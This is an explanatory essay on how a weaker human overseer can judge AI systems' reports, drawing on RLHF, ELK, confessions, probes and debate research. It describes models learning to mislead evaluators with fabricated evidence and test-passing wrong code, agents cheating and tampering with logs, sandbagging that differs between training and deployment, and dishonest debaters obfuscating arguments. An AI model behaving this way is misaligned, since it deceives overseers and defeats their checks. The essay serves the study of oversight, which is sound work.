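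The novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion, but Goldman thinks she can learn something from how the argument goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth answers as a weaker sign of expertise, but warns that well-coached witnesses can give them too. This sign is almost worthless in AI systems, because a language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. An unanswered objection is still some evidence. If the assessor mentions the two-millisecond test and the reporter replies by praising the other 411 tests, the overseer has a reason to side with the assessor.

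Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement with a first adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when she is wrong. Someone who merely repeats the first expert doesn't meet this condition. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the general principle behind Goldman's argument is false and that his formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, an overseer who gets the same verdict from ten copies of one AI model has good reason to suspect that nine of them add very little evidence.

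Credentials are harder to apply to AI. A degree shows that established experts examined someone and found her competent. The nearest equivalent for an AI assessor is its score on a test, and a high score in general programming may be little evidence of its skill with refund logs. A score from an outside group's test on payment software would be more useful, but that is a kind of track record.

Information about an assessor's interests is often easier to get, and it can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI assessor may also be biased, because its training may have rewarded it for objecting or for agreeing. The company that sells it may also sell the reporter, or a rival product. The overseer can often find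 out who built an assessor, but she is less likely to learn what behaviour they rewarded in training.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but he admits that novices often can't get them. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses' past testimony. An overseer of AI may be better off than a juror, because her company can run both systems on last year's releases and compare their verdicts with the refunds the bank paid.

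### When a reliable critic is usually wrong

A good overall record can still be misleading about disputes. Agolli shows this with an AI agent that checks its own work. The agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and an outside evaluator has warned that each rests on bad reasoning. The warnings are right in 900 cases. The other 100 conclusions are well founded, meaning the agent reasoned soundly.

The agent has an internal signal, such as its level of confidence, that affects whether it keeps a conclusion after a warning. The signal is present for 95% of the well-founded conclusions and 5% of the ill-founded ones, so the agent keeps 95 of the first and 45 of the second, or 140 in all. (It is a coincidence that 95 and 140 also appeared in the refund calculation.)

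A separate part of the agent, its self-assessment, judges whether each conclusion is justified. It can't use the signal, but it has a cue of its own, such as the result of a fallible check. It approves a conclusion when the cue is present and rejects it otherwise. Agolli supposes that the conclusions divide as follows:

| Does the agent keep the conclusion? | Does its self-assessment approve? | Well founded | Ill founded |
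|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 38 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 57 | 44 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 19 |
| No | No | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of 1,000 conclusions (it correctly approves 40 and correctly rejects 880), but giving it a veto over what the agent believes would add more errors than it removes. The veto changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of those. The agent rarely keeps a conclusion without good reason, so these disagreements include a large share of the self-assessment's mistakes.

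Agolli's score adds one point for each well-founded conclusion kept and subtracts one for each ill-founded conclusion kept. Keeping all 1,000 conclusions would score −800, and giving them all up would score 0. The agent scores 95 − 45 = 50 by following its signal. With the veto, it would score 38 − 1 = 37.

The self-assessment is still useful. Of the kept conclusions, only 1 of the 39 it approves is ill founded, compared with 44 of the 101 it rejects. Suppose the agent now has to report its conclusions, with the same scoring, and can check whether a conclusion is well founded before reporting it, with 0.2 points deducted for each check. Checking the 101 rejected conclusions would raise their score from 57 − 44 = 13 to 57 − 20.2 = 36.8, while checking the 39 approved ones would lower their score from 37 to 30.2. The agent does best by checking only the rejected ones.

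Agolli calls the resulting principle Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to scrutinise the conclusion, but not automatically to withdraw it. Before letting the self-assessment force a withdrawal, a designer needs evidence that this would make the agent better at separating sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

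Disagreement alone doesn't show which side to correct. Agolli contrasts this agent with an auditing agent that concludes someone paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in that ledger aren't unique, and the agent's self-assessment correctly identifies the error, but the agent ignores the assessment. The conflict looks the same from the outside in both cases, but the auditing agent should give up its conclusion.

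The numbers in Agolli's example are invented, and nobody has shown that an existing AI system works this way. There is some evidence that models contain information about their errors that they don't report. In one comparison by Orgad and colleagues (2025), a simple classifier using a model's internal states scored 0.85 at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, while the model's own assessment scored 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). As Agolli acknowledges, this concerns whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound.

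### Does this apply to a separate assessor?

Agolli's paper is about a conflict within one agent. Its point about selection also applies to a conflict between two parties, but its conclusion in favour of resisting the critic often doesn't.

The refund calculation showed a milder version of this effect. The assessor was right about 95% of all reports but only 68% of those it disputed. In a dispute, it was still more likely than the reporter to be right, because the reporter's record was weaker evidence than the agent's signal in Agolli's example.

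To side with the report, the overseer would need further evidence that distinguishes the 45 disputed reports that are right from the 95 that are wrong. Her own impression might do this. Suppose 80% of the 45 seem right to her, and 30% of the 95 do. Then about 36 right reports and 28 wrong ones would seem right, and she could be 56% confident in such a report. In general, a report that seems right to her is more likely right than wrong only if right reports seem right to her more than 95/45, or about 2.1, times as often as wrong ones do. If accepting a wrong report did ten times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, that ratio would have to be more than 21 for her to accept the report.

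An overseer who can't read the logs usually has no signal as good as that. The report seemed right to her because she didn't notice the flaw in the two-millisecond test, and other reports with the same flaw would seem just as right. A veteran engineer might have a reliable hunch that she can't explain, but she would have no reason to trust it over the assessor's judgment until someone had checked how her past disagreements with the assessor turned out.

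The most useful lesson from Agolli's example is that a company should investigate a sample of past disputes, and count how often each side was right, before it gives an assessor a veto or lets overseers overrule the assessor. Without that count, it seems wrong to place the burden of proof on the assessor, as Comparative Authority does. If an overseer has no good signal of her own and a mistake could be expensive, she should let the objection block the release until somebody has investigated it.

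### Besides accepting and rejecting

If the report has a 32% chance of being right, the overseer should no longer believe it, but she can't be sure it is wrong either, so she can suspend judgement about whether the release is safe. She can do the same at 69%, because a report with nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong is a poor basis for paying refunds. She still has to decide what to do with the release.

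She could have someone check only the disputed reports. Using Agolli's scoring and a cost of 0.2 points for each check, which we can suppose always finds the right answer, the average results for 1,000 refund reports are:

| Policy | Assessor always judges the evidence | 20% chance that it disputes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every report | 800 | 800 |
| Reject disputed reports | 850 | 680 |
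| Check disputed reports | 867 | 834 |
| Check every report | 700 | 700 |

Checking the disputed reports is best in both columns, as long as a check subtracts less than about 0.3 points. The overseer can therefore act on the assessor's objection without first deciding whether she trusts the assessor. She would have to decide if she could only obey the assessor or ignore it, because obeying is better if the assessor always judges the evidence and worse if there is a 20% chance that it doesn't.

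This policy misses errors that the assessor misses. In the first column, 860 reports go undisputed and 5 of them are wrong. If the overseer lost 100 points for each wrong report it accepted, instead of one, accepting all 860 would lose it 500 points. Checking them all would use only 172 points, so it would be better to check them too.

If nobody can do the check yet, she can pass the report on with a qualification, such as "All tests passed, but an assessor that is usually right considers this release unsafe, and nobody has resolved the dispute." This is accurate, and it prevents her colleagues from taking her signature to mean that the release is safe.

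She can also delay the release. Agolli points out that criticism can be a good reason to postpone an irreversible action even when it isn't a good enough reason to give up a belief. If a flaw would cost $200,000 and there is a 68% chance of one, releasing the software today has an expected cost of $136,000. Waiting until tomorrow would be worthwhile even if it cost a few thousand dollars, provided someone used the time to investigate.

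The simplest way to investigate may be to ask the assessor which log lines it objects to. If it points to the test that finished in two milliseconds, an engineer can rerun that test and see whether it contacts the database. The overseer could understand the result even though she would never have thought to look.

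## Does training make wrong reports look right to weaker overseers?

If the engineer reruns the test and finds that it never contacted the database, the overseer may wonder why the report looked so convincing. She may have missed something, but the developers may also have trained the reporter in a way that made its reports convincing whether or not they were true.

### Rewarding approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

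Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards correct answers only to the extent that people can recognise them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures of an answer: whether it is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how highly the reward model scores it. Training directly raises only the score. Human approval may also rise, because the reward model has learned people's weaknesses as well as their standards, but correctness might not.

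Suppose that during training the reporter writes two reports on the same release. One mentions that the double-payment test finished in two milliseconds and may not have contacted the database. The other says that all 412 tests passed. A grader who knows nothing about test times will find no fault with the second report, and might mark down the first because it sounds unfinished. If enough graders do this, the reporter will learn to leave such details out, even if neither it nor its developers intended to mislead anyone.

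Flattery has a similar cause. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth explains that training models to earn a "thumbs up" from human graders can make them too ready to agree with their users.

### People who graded the answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens under ordinary training. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

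The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether they were judging the model from before or after its training. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users.

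| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the models' work more often after training, but the work was barely more correct. In the first row, their judgments of the trained model's work were less accurate than random guessing.

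Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it, so carelessness doesn't explain these results. An overseer can be as responsible as Kornblith would ask and still accept more wrong reports after the model is trained.

Evaluators usually checked the model's programs by writing a few simple tests. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test, but after training they could pass all three to five, even though the model had never seen those tests. These wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. In one comparison, the trained model's code passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the earlier model's, but it did better on the evaluators' own tests.

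On the questions, the trained model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more persuasive evidence. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the problem came from rewarding something other than correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

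The experiment used small models from 2023, so its percentages are weak evidence about any current reporter. The reward for programs was also artificial, because the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model and instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They didn't study how the results would change with more expert evaluators. But a more capable model would presumably be at least as good at learning what its evaluators accept, and an overseer of a modern system often has less than ten minutes for each program.

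### Which reports should she doubt?

An overseer who learns that training can make a wrong report look sound has an undercutting defeater, like the factory visitor who learned about the red lights.

The red lights make widgets of every colour look alike. Training may not go that far. Suppose that half of all programs are correct, and that evaluators accept 80% of the correct ones both before and after training. (Both figures are invented.) If we combine them with the measured rates for wrong programs, the probability that an accepted program is correct is:

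Before training: 80 / (80 + 29.6) ≈ 73%

After training: 80 / (80 + 47.9) ≈ 63%

So the evaluators' approval would still be evidence that a program was correct, but weaker than before. On the same assumptions, the chance that an approved answer was correct would fall from 63% to 53% for questions with the chatbot users' reward. Approval would then be almost no evidence that an answer was correct, because 50% of the answers were correct to begin with.

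The overseer therefore has more reason to doubt some reports than others. If a report says that the refund page loads, she can open the page. A grader who did the same during training would have rejected every false report of this kind, so training the AI to win approval would also have trained it to report truthfully on such matters. If a report says that two simultaneous requests can't cause a double refund, and no grader could tell whether such claims were true, the fact that the report seems right to her may be no evidence that it is.

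The claims she can check only partly may be the most dangerous, because checking them makes her more confident. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment ran real tests and saw them pass. Writing a test that the reporter hadn't seen wouldn't solve the problem if it was the kind of test graders usually write. It would be better to try the release on 50 customers and compare their refunds with the bank's records, because that could reveal a fault she hadn't thought of.

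She may still have other good reasons to trust the reporter. If its good record is based on a count of double refunds in the bank's data, that record doesn't depend on how its reports looked to anyone.

She also has less reason to doubt bad news. If training discouraged the reporter from admitting serious faults and it reports one anyway, she should take the report seriously. This doesn't apply to trivial faults, because graders may have rewarded reports that seemed candid for admitting a few small problems.

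### What the system knows and what a person would conclude

When an AI system has information that its overseer lacks, training it to answer her questions truthfully would be very useful, but nobody can grade its answers to the questions she can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines this problem. Christiano founded ARC and had earlier helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback.

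They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a proposed series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos they would like. Most of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and still produce a video that looks fine.

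To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow take the theft into account. Christiano and colleagues say that in this sense it "knows" about the theft. They want to train another part of the system, which they also call a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People could train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

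Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and reports that. Both answer yes when the diamond is visibly safe and no when a thief visibly carries it away. They give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases.

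When the translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training data, they get the same scores, so training doesn't favor the translator. Mistakes in the labels would favor the simulator. Suppose a company's engineers label 1,000 old releases and wrongly call 30 unsafe ones safe. A perfect human simulator would match all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator would match only 970 and score lower. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem remains even if the labels are perfect.

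A human simulator would be nearly useless to the overseer in exactly the cases where she needs help. If it simulated her own judgement, it would call a release safe because the logs would look fine to her, so its report would add nothing to her own reading of them.

### Better training data

One natural response is to add cases in which the observers are wrong but somebody else knows the truth. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then record what happened. A reporter that repeated what the fooled observers believed would score lower. A software company could similarly plant faults in old releases.

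Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could pass this test by simulating a better human. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, the observers consider only three of them, and the operator exploits one of the others. A reporter that simulated someone who checked all 100 would catch the trick, but it would still miss a theft that worked in a way no person would understand.

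"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses giving people AI assistants to help them understand more complicated plans. It argues that this would let people label more cases reliably but wouldn't solve the problem in the worst case. It also argues against relying on more cameras, because a sufficiently capable system might fool those too, and because it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

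Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. Their argument therefore shows that good training scores don't guarantee a truthful reporter, but it doesn't show that training usually produces human simulators. Overseers can still usefully test what the reporter can detect by planting faults.

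### Knowing at least as much as the reporter

The overseer in these examples doesn't know whether the reporter has left something out. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano formally states what she would need to be confident that it hadn't. He asks when a question-answering system, which could be a group of people with AI assistants, is better informed than some other computation. The overseer wants the system made up of her and her assistants to be better informed than the reporter.

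We can find out what the overseer believes by asking her, but the reporter might not answer honestly, so Christiano would let us infer its beliefs from its behaviour in any reasonable way. For example, if a chess program gives up a piece to gain time, we might infer that it believes the time is worth more than the piece. On this approach, a reporter that has detected a double payment counts as believing that the payment was made twice, even if it never mentions it.

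The next step is to compare the two sets of beliefs. It would be too much to demand that the overseer's belief be more accurate on every question, because even learning a true fact can make a person less accurate about something else. Christiano instead defines "dominance" from the viewpoint of someone judging the comparison. Write E for that judge's expectations, E₁ for the assisted overseer's and E₂ for the reporter's. The overseer dominates the reporter if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations:

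E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The overseer dominates the reporter if the judge still trusts her estimate after learning what the reporter believes. Suppose the assisted overseer expects the release to pay two customers twice, and the reporter's inner workings imply that it will pay 400 customers twice. If she dominates the reporter, a judge who hears both figures will still expect about two. A judge who moves towards 400 thinks the reporter has picked up something that she and her assistants missed.

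Dominance resembles the condition for deference that Dorst and colleagues describe, but it is harder to satisfy. You might rely on an expert until you heard what a second expert thought, whereas dominance requires that the second expert's opinion make no difference.

A way of assisting the overseer is "ascription universal" if it can be scaled up to dominate any computation. Ideally, the assisted overseer would need only slightly more computing power than the system she oversees. Christiano hoped that a debate between AI systems might meet this standard, but thought none of the practical versions he considered would do so without further ideas.

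Justified trust doesn't always require this much, since a good record can be enough. But a record may not cover new kinds of fault, and dominance would give her a reason to think the reporter hadn't left out any it had noticed.

The definition also depends heavily on who is judging. An overseer who has never heard of suspicious test times might think that she and her assistants know everything relevant that the reporter does. The assessor, who understands them, might disagree. Christiano acknowledges that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his viewpoint unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. So if the overseer and the assessor disagree about a report, they may also disagree about whether the overseer's method of checking it is good enough.

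He thought a better definition might avoid this by using justified belief directly. But he wrote, "I have no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief", and judged philosophers' progress on similar problems inadequate for his purposes. An internalist might not mind, since the definition he gave suits someone asking what the overseer can reasonably believe from her own perspective, but an externalist would still want to know whether her method catches faults.

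Christiano called the definition preliminary and chose an awkward name to leave room for better ones. In 2021, he and his colleagues hoped to make significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year. In October 2026, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he put ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than 50% and said its research probably wouldn't fundamentally change people's ability to control AI. He also expected reinforcement learning from human feedback to "probably break down at some point". Neither problem seems to have a solution an overseer could use now.

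### Punishing reports that mislead

Developers can also penalise a model when they catch it cheating. In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto about the risk that AI systems will escape human control. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to the published version, one of the lectures' claims is that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano described the available fixes as promising but partial.

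It is easy to see how this could happen, because a penalty applies only to the cheating that somebody notices. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 60% of the time and earns one point when it does. A cheat earns one point if nobody notices and loses one if somebody does. If developers catch 80% of crude cheats but only 10% of subtle ones, the average scores are:

- honest work: 0.6
- crude cheating: 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6
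- subtle cheating: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

The penalty makes crude cheating a bad strategy, but training would still reward subtle cheating more than honest work. To make honest work the best strategy, the developers would have to catch more than 20% of subtle cheats or subtract more than three points for each one caught. Larger penalties would also apply to honest work they mistook for cheating.

Christiano's main example in the first lecture was AI agents taking a computer security test. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said the agents cheated to get a good score and tampered with logs along the way. The overseer and the assessor have both assumed that the logs show what happened. If the reporter could alter them, the assessor's skill at reading logs might not help, and both could agree on a false conclusion. The company should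 store the logs where the reporter can't change them.

### Rewarding admissions of fault

Developers could reward a model for admitting its mistakes instead of penalising bad reports. OpenAI has worked on this under the name "confessions". This addresses Greenblatt's complaint that models lose reward by pointing out problems in their work. A model would have less reason to leave out its faults if its score for admitting them were entirely separate from its score for the task.

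But somebody still has to decide whether an admission is complete. If the reporter confesses to three small faults and leaves out the double payments, a grader who doesn't know about those payments may give it full marks for honesty. Confessions should therefore work best for faults that the grader can confirm once the model has pointed them out. An engineer could rerun the two-millisecond test, for example. The overseer should give much more weight to a confession that reveals such a fault than to a statement that there was nothing to confess.

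### Looking inside the model

Overseers could also use signals from inside the model, which don't depend on whether its answer looks right. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany a particular concept or behaviour.

Wen and colleagues tried this on their own model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training, and the probe did no better than chance. A similar probe had scored 0.993 out of 1 at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them in certain circumstances. An overseer therefore shouldn't trust a probe merely because it detects faults that somebody created on purpose. The failure doesn't rule out probes altogether, because the classifier that Orgad and colleagues tested did much better at separating a model's right answers from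 its wrong ones.

Booth reports a more hopeful result from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In November 2026, Goodfire published a method that uses probes during training, so that a model earns reward for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer. In one experiment, researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces this cheating, but has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones.

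A probe that supplies the reward is also a kind of overseer, and a model might learn to earn high reward from it without becoming more honest. To find out whether this had happened, Goodfire or anyone else using its method would need to check the model's behaviour with a measure that wasn't used in training.

### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes an experiment by Ryd and colleagues on whether training by a weaker supervisor can recover good work from a model that is holding back. One team trained a model to give plausible but wrong answers to questions in maths, science and programming. A second team tried to restore its real performance using only a few answers known to be correct and weaker AI models to judge its answers.

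Reinforcement learning with the weaker supervisor almost always failed. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model got better at producing wrong answers that its supervisor accepted, so its reward rose without its accuracy improving.

The second team did much better when it trained the model to imitate the weaker supervisor's answers before using reinforcement learning. This recovered between 88% and 99% of the model's full performance. The imitation seems to have broken the model's habit of answering wrongly, so it tried some correct answers and was rewarded for them. Imitating just ten verified answers, without reinforcement learning, recovered between 83% and 99%.

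These results are encouraging for an overseer who can't judge most answers but can get a few reliable ones from a specialist. They also fit Wen and colleagues' finding that training on actual correctness produced far fewer misleading answers. But the tasks were short, and a model deliberately trained to answer badly may be easier to correct than one that learned to do so on its own.

The method also worked much less well when the model could tell whether it was in training or in real use. With the weakest supervisor, the share of performance that the second team recovered fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. In some cases the model learned to answer correctly during training but kept its ability to answer wrongly afterwards. An overseer who wanted to rely on this kind of training would therefore need evidence that the reporter couldn't distinguish her releases from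 the ones its developers trained it on.

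## Can a weaker judge reach the truth by hearing both sides?

An overseer who can't tell whether a release is safe may still be able to tell which of two AI systems is right about one line in a settings file. Debate is an oversight method meant to reduce her large question to a small one like this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Developers reward the winning system, so each system gains by exposing whatever the other got wrong or left out. The reporter could leave out the two-millisecond test because its graders wouldn't have noticed, but in a debate the assessor would earn a reward for mentioning it.

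### From a whole release to one line

Suppose the overseer is the judge. The reporter claims that the release can't refund anyone twice, because the double-payment test passed. The assessor answers that the test finished in two milliseconds and so never contacted the database. The reporter replies that the test uses a copy of the database held in memory, which responds that quickly. The assessor replies that the settings file for this build switches the copy off. The overseer can open the file, check the setting and rule for whichever system described it correctly, without knowing how fast a database responds.

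In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give a similar example, in which a dispute about a large code change comes down to which version of a software library the company is running.

If the copy is switched off, the reporter loses, even though that line only undercuts the test and isn't evidence of a flaw. The overseer can still learn something about the whole release from the ruling, because both systems chose what to argue about. If the reporter had better evidence than this test, it should have used it. A reporter that chose its arguments badly could therefore lose a debate about safe software.

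Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In consultancy, the overseer herself would have to think to ask about the test's running time.

Debate also lets her believe a report because a wrong one would probably have lost, rather than because of her impression of the logs. The strength of this reason depends on how often the assessor can demonstrate a flaw when there is one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 reports are right and that the reporter successfully defends 855 of them. If the assessor exposes 80 of the 100 wrong reports, 20 wrong ones survive, and a surviving report has about a 98% chance of being right (855 out of 875). If it exposes only 10, the chance is about 90% (855 out of 945), the same as before the debate.

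### What a limited judge can decide

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate and supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. The judge in the analogy can work only in "polynomial time", which means that its working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Judging directly, this judge can answer only NP questions, those where a "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. With a debate between two perfect players, the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a similarly limited amount of memory but unlimited time. Computer scientists think that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

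A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win. To prove this directly, it would have to show a winning answer to every possible reply by Black. If each player always had 20 possible moves and the game lasted ten moves, there would be 20^10, or about 10 trillion, lines of play. In a debate, the first system plays White's best move, the second plays Black's best reply, and so on. The judge looks only at the final position. In symbols, where the a's are the first debater's moves and the b's are the second's, the claim is true if:

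∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … the judge sees a win for White

Here ∃ means "there is a move" and ∀ means "for every reply". If White can force a win, the first debater always has a move that keeps the win available. Otherwise, the second debater always has a reply that prevents the win. So if both debaters play perfectly, a single line of play shows whether White can force a win, without anyone checking all 10 trillion lines.

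The result assumes that both debaters can find their best moves, however hard that is, and that the judge judges the last position correctly. Neither assumption is realistic for refund software. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether debate works in practice depends partly on empirical questions about people.

They also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, in which two AI agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. This shows that a very limited judge can benefit from opponents who choose what to show it. The result is weak evidence about people reading arguments, because eloquent wording can sway people and the agents had no way to use it.

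### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem with debates of this kind, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent can't find the mistake, even if both know there is one. Such arguments arose in experiments without anyone training debaters to make them.

Her example concerns prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime without finding its factors, and for some of these numbers nobody knows a quick way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that one such number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Its opponent knows that some range does but can't tell which, so it usually challenges a true claim and loses.

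The same could happen with refunds. Suppose a release fails for one of 1,000 combinations of simultaneous requests. The assessor recognises a style of code that always has some fault of this kind, but can't locate it. The reporter divides the combinations into ten groups and claims that every group is safe. The assessor picks one, the reporter divides that into ten, and after three rounds they reach a single combination. The chance that it is the faulty one is 1 in 1,000, so the overseer will almost certainly rule that the reporter is right, but she would be wrong to infer that the release is safe.

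The assessor might explain its suspicion instead. That would work if the overseer could check the explanation, but in the hardest cases the assessor's reasons for expecting a fault will be as difficult for her to check as the code.

One solution is to make the reporter give its full argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which the side defending the correct answer has the higher expected reward even with limited computing time. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the debaters must write out a complete argument that people could judge. For a code change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

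### Betting on the assessor's mistakes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a protocol that didn't require a complete argument and that obfuscation couldn't defeat. In prover-estimator debate, the reporter is the "prover" and the assessor is the "estimator". A debate proceeds as follows:

1. The reporter makes a claim, and the assessor says how probable it is.
2. The reporter divides the claim into smaller claims that would together settle it.
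3. The assessor gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The reporter chooses one of these claims to examine next, and says whether the assessor's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the last three steps on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, the reporter gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the assessor's error and loses if it didn't. Until the last round, an "error" is a mismatch between the probability the assessor gave a claim and the probabilities it gives the parts of that claim. In the last round, the assessor's probability is compared with a person's judgement instead.

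Here the reporter has to find a flaw in the assessor's probabilities, whereas in the older form of debate the assessor had to find the flaw in the reporter's argument. So if neither can find a flaw, the assessor wins.

In the refund case, the assessor can give each of the ten groups a 90% chance of being safe. The group the reporter picks is probably safe, in which case 90% was too low by only 10 percentage points. When the reporter divides that group into ten, the assessor gives each part a 99% chance, which is too low by at most one point. The reporter is rewarded in proportion to these errors, so it gains very little by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it.

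Their main theorem has two parts. An honest reporter wins on average, whatever the assessor does, if it can answer every claim that comes up and its argument is "stable". And for any reporter, honest or not, there is an assessor with somewhat more computing power that can keep the reporter's average reward low unless its answers are usually correct. In symbols, where d is the number of times the debaters divide a claim, ρ measures stability and η is a small allowance for error:

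honest reporter's average reward ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

any reporter's average reward ≤ (probability that its answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

A reporter that always gave wrong answers could therefore earn no more than η on average against the right assessor.

### Stable arguments and weak links

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε.

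Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose two-thirds did. To overturn the majority, critics would have to discredit a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. So each favourable study would need a 25% chance of being wrong before the majority could be certain to fail. This makes ρ 4, because 4 × 25% = 100%.

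Many safety claims are different because a single fault makes them false. If a release is safe only when all ten groups of requests are safe, and each has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance of a fault somewhere can be as high as 10%. So ρ is 10, the same as the number of parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise that their method takes less work than checking the entire argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts. It may therefore be least useful for safety arguments like this one, which are the kind an overseer of refund software would especially like to settle.

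They suggest that a programmer could make such an argument more stable with reliable test coverage, so that the tests together support the code even if any one of them is misleading. The claim about double payments was supported by only one test. Three tests that could each detect the fault in a different way would make a better argument, both for a human reader and in a debate.

When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the reporter's claim even if it is true. For an overseer who wants to be justified in the reports she accepts, this is a better error than accepting a false claim, though the company will have to delay some good releases.

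The bound on the assessor's extra computation can also be large. It contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each division, which is 64 for two parts but more than a billion for ten. Dividing claims in two keeps this factor small but requires more rounds, and the honest reporter's guaranteed reward shrinks with every round. With ρ equal to 4, that reward is at least 1/256 after three divisions but could be as small as one in four million after ten. Developers would need a great many debates to detect a difference that small.

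An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and corrected the error.

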